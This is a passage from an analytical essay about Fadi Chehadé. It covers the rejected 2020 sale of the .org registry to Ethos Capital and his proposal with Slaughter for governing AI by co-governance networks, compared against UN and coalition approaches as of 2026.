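The sellers and the buyer argued for the sale in letters to ICANN and Congress, signed by Nevett, Brooks and Sullivan (2020), the Internet Society's chief executive. They argued that PIR had little to invest in new services because it gave its whole surplus to the Internet Society each year. They said a new owner could invest in PIR, while the endowment would free the Internet Society from depending on a single business to fund its work on internet access and security. They also pointed out that a for-profit company had run .org from 1993 to 2003, and that most retailers of .org names were for-profit. In their view, Ethos had every reason to protect the domain's reputation because it was the most valuable thing Ethos was buying. Vint Cerf also supported the deal.

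A coalition of 824 non-profits, including the Girl Scouts, signed a letter against the sale. Members of Congress, ICANN's committee for ordinary users and UN human rights experts also raised concerns. Protesters delivered a petition to ICANN's office in Los Angeles in January 2020.

Debt was one of the critics' main objections. Sullivan and his co-signatories replied that first-year interest would be $24 million, well below the $58 million a year PIR was then paying the Internet Society. That is a good answer on interest, but PIR would also have to repay the loan, start paying tax and earn a return for its investors. Becerra (2020), in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, noted that the loan would fall due in five years and that Ethos had not identified the new services that were supposed to raise the money.

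Ethos promised that price increases would average no more than 10 per cent a year, or about a dollar at first. The Internet Society's *News relating to the sale of PIR*, a message on a mailing list for the society's chapters, shows that under the version Ethos offered in February 2020, the maximum fee would have risen with compounding from $9.93 in 2019 to $21.29 in 2027, with no limit afterwards. PIR's contract ran until 2029 and favoured renewal, so the owner could eventually have charged what it liked.

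Opponents also worried that a company under pressure to make money would suspend names to please governments or large businesses. Sullivan and his co-signatories cited PIR's record in 2019, when it suspended more than 36,000 names for technical abuse such as phishing but only ten for website content. That was its record as a non-profit, however, and opponents feared that a new owner would behave differently.

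Secrecy made all of these promises harder to judge. The parties published their answers to ICANN's questions and called the process the most transparent of its kind. But they blacked out some passages, and PIR would not tell ICANN exactly how much of the company each investor would own.

### Whether the stewardship council could have bound Ethos

Ethos promised a stewardship council from the start. In January 2020 the council was to be largely an advisory body that would help spend a charitable fund. On 21 February Ethos offered to write its commitments into PIR's contract with ICANN, so that PIR could not change them alone and they would also bind any later owner of the registry.

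The council would have seven members, and a two-thirds majority of them could veto changes to PIR's policies on free expression and the use of customers' data. The Internet Governance Project welcomed this veto and thought the contract would protect .org's users better than stopping the sale. But its analysts were disappointed that PIR's board would control who sat on the council. They proposed reserving seats for outside bodies, such as ICANN's non-commercial users and the Internet Engineering Task Force.

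Under the first version, PIR's board would appoint five of the council's original members, as CircleID's *Binding .ORG and the Community Together* (2020) explains, and an independent nomination process would fill the other seats. Ethos later agreed to let an executive search firm choose the members through an open process, according to Digital Watch's *Ethos announces strengthened public interest commitments for .org*. But PIR's board would still have to approve them. In *Digital Norms*, Abusitta-Ouri and Chehadé had written that host institutions should have no say over who sat on a network. The council's charter gave PIR's board such a say, although Chehadé's part in drafting it is unclear.

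Grogan (2020) describes a procedure for enforcing the commitments, in which anyone harmed by a breach could complain to ICANN, and ICANN could refer the case to a panel whose conclusions would bind PIR. The council's limited powers were the weak point. Amy Sample Ward of the non-profit technology group NTEN and Cindy Cohn of EFF pointed out, in an open letter to Chehadé, Brooks and Nevett in The NonProfit Times, that the charter gave the council no say over prices, budgets or daily operations. The council had no guaranteed access to information. PIR could also suspend names whenever it judged that its existing anti-abuse policy or the law required it.

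The council could therefore have stopped Ethos from rewriting two kinds of policy, if its members were willing to defy the board that had approved their appointments. It would have had no power over the company's decisions to borrow more, pay out profits or sell PIR. The price limit was a firmer commitment because the contract would set out the figures, leaving nothing for the council to interpret, but the limit was generous and temporary.

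### The attorney general and the refusal

ICANN is a California non-profit, and the state's attorney general supervises such organisations. Xavier Becerra, then attorney general, demanded documents from ICANN in January 2020, and on 15 April he urged its board to reject the sale. He cited the loan, Ethos's lack of a track record and PIR's loss of non-profit status, which was one reason ICANN had chosen PIR in 2002. He warned that he would take "whatever action necessary" to protect the non-profit community. The next day ICANN and PIR moved the deadline for a decision to 4 May.

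ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April, mainly because it had given .org to a non-profit with a public mission and was now being asked to trust a company with duties to its investors. The directors found that the debt would benefit the Internet Society, Ethos and the other investors rather than PIR or its users. They thought the council might become "captured by or beholden to" the owners, and they did not want ICANN to take over the job of holding PIR to its promises.

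Other doubts concerned Ethos itself. The firm said it planned to hold PIR for ten years, but it was not obliged to, and it had never run a registry. The directors had also seen no evidence that PIR needed a new owner to pursue the improvements Ethos promised. This only partly answers the Internet Society's argument that PIR lacked money rather than permission. But the society could have left more of the surplus with PIR, and Ethos's investors would also want a share.

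The directors stressed that they were not judging private equity or for-profit registries in general. They called Becerra's letter one factor among several. They had begun questioning PIR in December, before he became involved, but many of their reasons matched his, so it is hard to know how they would have voted without him. The Internet Society complained that ICANN had "acted as a regulatory body it was never meant to be". Ethos said the decision "sets a dangerous precedent" (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*).

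Some people on both sides worried about ICANN's independence. In CircleID's *Preserving ICANN's Independence Through Bold Action, Not Inaction* (2020), an opponent of the sale agreed with a critic of Becerra that repeated government intervention would harm ICANN. The opponent proposed that the board reject the deal on its own grounds, so that regulators would have no reason to step in.

### "Keep the Geeks in Charge of the Internet"

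On 7 July 2020, just over two months after the refusal, Chehadé addressed outside pressure in *Keep the geeks in charge of the Internet*. He argues that "geeks, not governments" should be in charge of domain names and IP addresses, through engineers' institutions such as ICANN, because governments could use that control to split the internet or restrict what people do on it. He recalls that a group of states tried to take control at a UN conference in 2012, and warns that authoritarian governments are trying again through the ITU.

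In the fuller text in the Taipei Times (2020), Chehadé also accuses "extreme activist groups" and democratic governments of carelessly intruding on these institutions, and he warns against trying to reshape the decisions of bodies like ICANN from outside. His example is President Trump's threat to regulate social media companies. He does not mention .org, where campaigners and a state official had just helped to defeat his client, though the warning could be read as a comment on it. The newspaper's note on the author gives only his former post at ICANN and omits his work for a firm ICANN had just turned down.

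He does not discuss private owners either, although his principle could apply to them. He writes that no authority should control the identifiers unless it is committed to keeping the internet "an open, global and common good". A company that can suspend more than ten million names, or raise their prices, has a good deal of control over identifiers, so it is fair to ask whether it is committed to the common good. In his defence, a registry runs one domain under ICANN's rules and has no power over the whole system. For-profit companies such as Verisign have also long run registries without taking over ICANN. His argument therefore does not rule out a sale like the one Ethos wanted, but it gives no reason to exempt the buyer from scrutiny.

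His objection to outside interference also applies much more to Becerra than to the campaigners. Non-profits that hold .org names are among those ICANN is meant to listen to, and many of them used the channels it offers, including a public forum in March 2020. Chehadé himself praises decision-making that includes civil society.

### Donuts

By the middle of July 2020, Ethos's website listed Chehadé as co-chief executive. Domain Name Wire found that an archived copy from 15 June did not include him. The July version listed eight people, three of whom had worked at ICANN.

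Ethos then bought a majority stake in Donuts, the registry company that ABRY had acquired in 2018, as Neylon (2021) reported on 1 April 2021 in *Secretive Investment Company Ethos Capital Now Owns Donuts*. Donuts had recently taken over Afilias, the contractor that ran .org's technical systems, so Ethos gained control of those systems despite having failed to buy the registry. EFF (2021) warned that the purchase raised the same danger of censorship for profit. The danger for .org was smaller than in 2020, because PIR remained a non-profit and still set the fees and policies. Ethos had much more freedom with the domains that Donuts ran in its own right.

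Donuts renamed itself Identity Digital in 2022. ICANNWiki's *Fadi Chehadé* and Project Syndicate's author page, *Fadi Chehadé*, list him as co-chief executive of Ethos, whose registry business depends on contracts with ICANN, which he used to run.

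## The proposal for governing artificial intelligence

In *AI's Pugwash Moment*, published on 24 July 2023, Slaughter and Chehadé applied co-governance to artificial intelligence. They called for an international movement of scientists, philosophers and humanitarians to agree on a framework for governing AI, and sketched the institutions that could carry it out. As of May 2024, Project Syndicate listed nothing newer by Chehadé, so his position on AI predates the UN's present AI bodies.

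### The Pugwash precedent

Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957 to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. They were responding to a call from the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein. The meeting grew into the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The scientists could work out proposals across the Cold War divide and take them home, but they could not commit their governments, and states negotiated the arms control treaties.

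Slaughter and Chehadé want a similar movement for AI because they think it also poses an existential risk, although they consider its destructive capacity "more theoretical than real" so far. The movement could build on existing work, since the US government had already published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the European Union, the OECD and UNESCO had issued their own principles. It would connect the people behind such initiatives, help them agree on the necessary measures and ensure that these were widely implemented.

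That last task is the hardest because all four documents are voluntary. Unlike the Pugwash scientists, many leading AI researchers work for the companies the framework would govern.

### An institution for each function

Slaughter and Chehadé take four functions of AI governance from a paper they do not name. It is almost certainly *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which came out the same month and has the same four headings. Ho, Barnhart and several co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The paper calls the four "objectives" and uses "functions" for eight more specific jobs, such as setting standards and monitoring compliance.

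The institutions' design seems to come from a book on foreign policy by Slaughter (2017), in *The Chessboard and the Web*, who sorts networks by the work they do. A "cumulation" network, for example, divides a large job among many contributors and gathers the results in one place, as Wikipedia does. The two sets of proposals compare as follows:

| Objective | Slaughter and Chehadé | Ho and colleagues |
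|---|---|---|
| Ensuring safe development and use | A cumulation network to monitor harm, and a body with the power to act | An expert commission and a standards organisation, perhaps with a joint safety research project |
| Spreading beneficial technology | An innovation and collaboration network | A public-private partnership to provide access to advanced AI |
| Harmonising regulation | A multi-hub co-governance network | A standards organisation that also helps countries apply the standards |
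| Managing geopolitical risks | No separate design | Monitoring of compliance and control of inputs such as chips |

Slaughter and Chehadé's model for monitoring harm is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which pulls together research from around the world. They cite a similar body, the Global AI Observatory, which the Carnegie Council's Artificial Intelligence and Equality Initiative had recently proposed. Ho and colleagues also take the climate panel as a precedent for their expert commission, but they warn that research on advanced AI is still limited and that politics could intrude. An observatory would also face the difficulty that AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems and could withhold it.

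The network for spreading benefits would have many scattered members, to bring in ideas from as many places as possible, and a few hubs to put those ideas into practice and prevent exploitation. Each hub might serve a region or one of the UN's development goals. This structure would help people share methods, but Slaughter and Chehadé do not say who would pay for computing power. Ho and colleagues point out that poor internet access and a lack of trained staff could also keep some countries from benefiting.

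Chehadé's own plan appears under the third function. Slaughter and Chehadé argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for a few central regulators to manage alone. They propose a loose network with many hubs, open to as many participants as possible. Stakeholders would write norms and guidelines together, and regulators could try different approaches. Their models are ICANN, the Internet Society, the Internet Governance Forum and the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards.

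They list geopolitical risk as a function but propose no institution for it. This gap is serious because geopolitical risk is the only objective for which Ho and colleagues give a firm "yes" to both monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. A voluntary network is least able to do those two jobs, and even Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult.

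### A body with the power to decide

The main change since 2019 is the call for a central authority. The earlier co-governance plan had no one at the centre who could give orders and left enforcement to existing authorities. In 2023, Slaughter and Chehadé conceded that a hub for gathering information cannot act quickly on what it learns. They concluded that governing AI still requires a "hierarchical multilateral institution" that can take decisions and carry them out, such as a functioning UN Security Council.

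Slaughter had argued in 2017 that networks need some hierarchy to control quality and make quick decisions. Her example was the Wikimedia Foundation, whose paid staff design Wikipedia's software and mediate disputes. But the foundation is a small office that supports a network of volunteers. An institution that could overrule AI companies, and perhaps governments, would be a much bigger step. Slaughter and Chehadé give it one sentence and do not say who would belong to it, what it could order or how it would relate to the co-governance network. The word "functioning" also hints at a problem, because any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, and they include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

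The idea seems to conflict with Chehadé's 2020 argument that "geeks, not governments" should run the internet's identifiers. He could reply that governments might break the identifier system, which already works, whereas AI has no comparable system to protect.

### Ukraine's request to remove .ru

Slaughter and Chehadé use one example to show that the internet's institutions can handle political as well as technical questions. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to revoke the Russian domains .ru, .рф and .su. He also asked it to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg and to help revoke the security certificates of Russian websites. He argued that these measures would limit propaganda and steer people towards reliable information.

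ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March, replying that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority", according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*. In *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*, ICANN vice president Olive (2022) told community leaders that ICANN's work on country domains is mainly to check requests from within the country concerned.

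Slaughter and Chehadé therefore report the outcome correctly but get some details wrong. They write that 12 institutions in four countries manage the root zone. Those institutions run the root servers, which give out copies of the zone, while ICANN handles changes to it. They also write that the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) declined the request, but ICANN performs the IANA functions, and its chief executive gave the answer. CircleID's *Ukrainian Representatives to ICANN Ask for Russia’s Domain to Be Revoked* reports that a Ukrainian representative had written to both ICANN and IANA, which may explain the wording.

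The example also gives little support to governing by network, because no group of stakeholders met to weigh Ukraine's case. Marby replied within two days, and Olive sent the reply to community leaders afterwards. ICANN's communities had, however, helped to write the policies that limited what Marby could do, and those limits protected a shared resource in wartime. But ICANN refused to take up the political question, and an AI body that had to stop a dangerous system would fail if it did the same.

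### An illustration: reporting AI incidents

Slaughter and Chehadé do not trace an AI norm from drafting to enforcement, but their proposal can be tested with a hypothetical norm that companies should report serious failures of their AI systems, such as a medical model recommending a dangerous dose.

Under the co-governance plan, a university or foundation could host a small drafting group from AI companies, hospitals, regulators and patients' organisations. The group would decide what counts as a serious failure, how soon it must be reported and which details to publish. Other interested people would comment on the drafts. The multi-hub network could then encourage regulators in different countries to accept the same reporting form, which would save companies work, and a cumulation hub could search the reports for patterns. Slaughter and Chehadé cite a US government system for reporting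 cybersecurity incidents as an example of such a hub.

Companies could adopt the norm voluntarily, hospitals could require it in their contracts, and governments could turn it into law. Until a contract or law required it, a company that refused would face little more than criticism. It could keep selling its models and might even look safer than its competitors because it had disclosed fewer failures. By contrast, a registry that refused to follow an ICANN policy could lose its domain.

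The cumulation hub could warn the public about an urgent danger, but it could not order a company to withdraw a model. Only a national regulator or the hierarchical institution that Slaughter and Chehadé want could do that. The reports would still be useful in an emergency. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House research paper from March 2026, includes case studies of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattacks and COVID-19. They suggest that governments respond best to a crisis when they can rely on existing institutions and monitoring systems.

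### Whether internet governance is a good model

Supporters of the analogy mostly focus on who should take part. Komaitis (2023) draws on his experience, including almost ten years at the Internet Society, to argue in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* that AI is too complicated for governments or companies to govern alone, that developing countries need a role from the start, and that civil society helps keep human rights on the agenda. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN director, agrees that AI governance should be multistakeholder and should consider technical and political questions together in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* (2026). These are good reasons to involve many groups in writing the rules, but they do not explain why a company would obey those rules.

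The internet's root zone, a shared directory, gives companies a reason to cooperate. AI has no such directory, and a developer can train and sell a model without being listed anywhere. Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to a point of control. Ho and colleagues note that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales of some chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But network operators accept ICANN's directory because they all benefit from using the same one, whereas export controls deny technology to a rival country, which gives that country a reason to build its own supply rather than cooperate.

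AI developers also have less need to make their products work together. In *Bridging Internet and AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), an IGF conference session, co-chair Luca Belli contrasted the internet's open design with AI systems that are often proprietary and opaque. He recalled Vint Cerf's description of the internet and AI as "two different beasts". Renata Mielli of CGI.br, the Brazilian committee that organised NETmundial, discussed whether her committee's ten internet principles suited AI. She thought human rights and collaborative governance applied to AI but net neutrality did not, and that AI needed additional rules on transparency.

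Cerf pointed to a partial exception at the same session. AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, need common standards to exchange information. A company whose agents could not communicate with other companies' agents might lose customers, so voluntary standards could work for agents much as they do for internet protocols. But those standards would not determine how a company tests a model for dangerous abilities.

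Competition between states is another obstacle, because a government may hesitate to regulate its own companies if it thinks a rival will overtake them. A critic of Slaughter's earlier work, writing on the political science site Good Authority, accepted that networks matter in world politics but thought she was wrong to expect less zero-sum conflict, in which one side gains what the other loses. That criticism also applies to the 2023 proposal, which includes no plan for managing geopolitical risk.

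Even Kleinwächter thinks AI needs rules "much more than Internet Governance" did, because its risks are greater and its systems can act more autonomously. In Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021), the researcher Nanjira Sambuli writes that multistakeholder groups have often done well with narrow technical standards, but that disputes over ethics and rights bring in conflicting political views. If a group cannot enforce its decisions, powerful governments and companies can make the important decisions elsewhere. Sambuli also counts about 600 voluntary governance schemes for technology, far more than a small charity can follow. Connecting them, as Slaughter and Chehadé propose, would ease that burden but would not make the schemes enforceable.

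Internet governance therefore offers a better model for writing AI rules than for making companies follow them.

### A coalition with sanctions

Paul Twomey, another former ICANN chief executive, who served from 2003 to 2009, has reached a different conclusion. In *Coalition-Based Digital Governance in the Era of AI* (2026), he and the economist Dennis Snower argue for a coalition. They consider worldwide coordination infeasible and national regulation insufficient, and call a coalition a "second-best yet effective solution". Its members would share technical standards and coordinate enforcement, with trade measures to encourage compliance and sanctions as a stronger tool.

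This plan offers a clearer way to deal with a company that refuses to report incidents, because coalition members could make reporting a condition of access to their markets. Its effectiveness would depend on the size of those markets and on whether the main AI powers joined. Slaughter and Chehadé's network would be open to more participants but have less power over them.

A coalition also has a problem with legitimacy. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a critique of another such proposal, points out that people are more likely to accept rules they helped make. It notes that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and international inspections were designed for rivals as well as friends. But those inspections are hard to copy. The critique acknowledges that verification has always been difficult for biological and cyber weapons, and talks on inspecting biological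 weapons collapsed in 2001.

### What exists in late 2026

The UN has since built parts of what Slaughter and Chehadé described. In 2023 Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which did not include Chehadé. Its recommendations contributed to the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The compact provided for an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

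The 40-member panel began work in 2026 under Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of Ho's co-authors. It most closely matches the Global AI Observatory, because it gathers evidence and leaves decisions to others. Guterres introduced its first report when the Dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Nearly 4,000 people were due to take part. One of the co-chairs said the aim was to understand differences and find areas of agreement, so the Dialogue is more like the Internet Governance Forum than a network that writes norms.

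Guterres also announced that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a network to share AI skills and knowledge. These centres resemble the hubs in Slaughter and Chehadé's innovation and collaboration network. Guterres called for common safety standards for the most advanced systems and asked companies to pledge that they would test AI products for children before release. But he could not enforce either request, and the UN has no AI institution with the decision-making power that Slaughter and Chehadé thought necessary.

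The US government opposes even the present arrangements. It voted against the panel's appointment in February 2026, and Kleinwächter quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying "We totally reject global governance of AI". China supports the UN process but has also proposed a separate AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai. Chatham House says that the UN lacks speed and technical capacity, and that its search for consensus can weaken agreements. Because the two leading AI powers disagree so much, a body that could overrule either of them is unlikely.

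The US government has instead sought voluntary commitments from AI companies, which made a set of commitments in September 2026. Companies choose whether to sign up, as with Chehadé's digital norms. But these commitments are between companies and one government, whereas Slaughter and Chehadé wanted civic groups and many countries to help write the rules.
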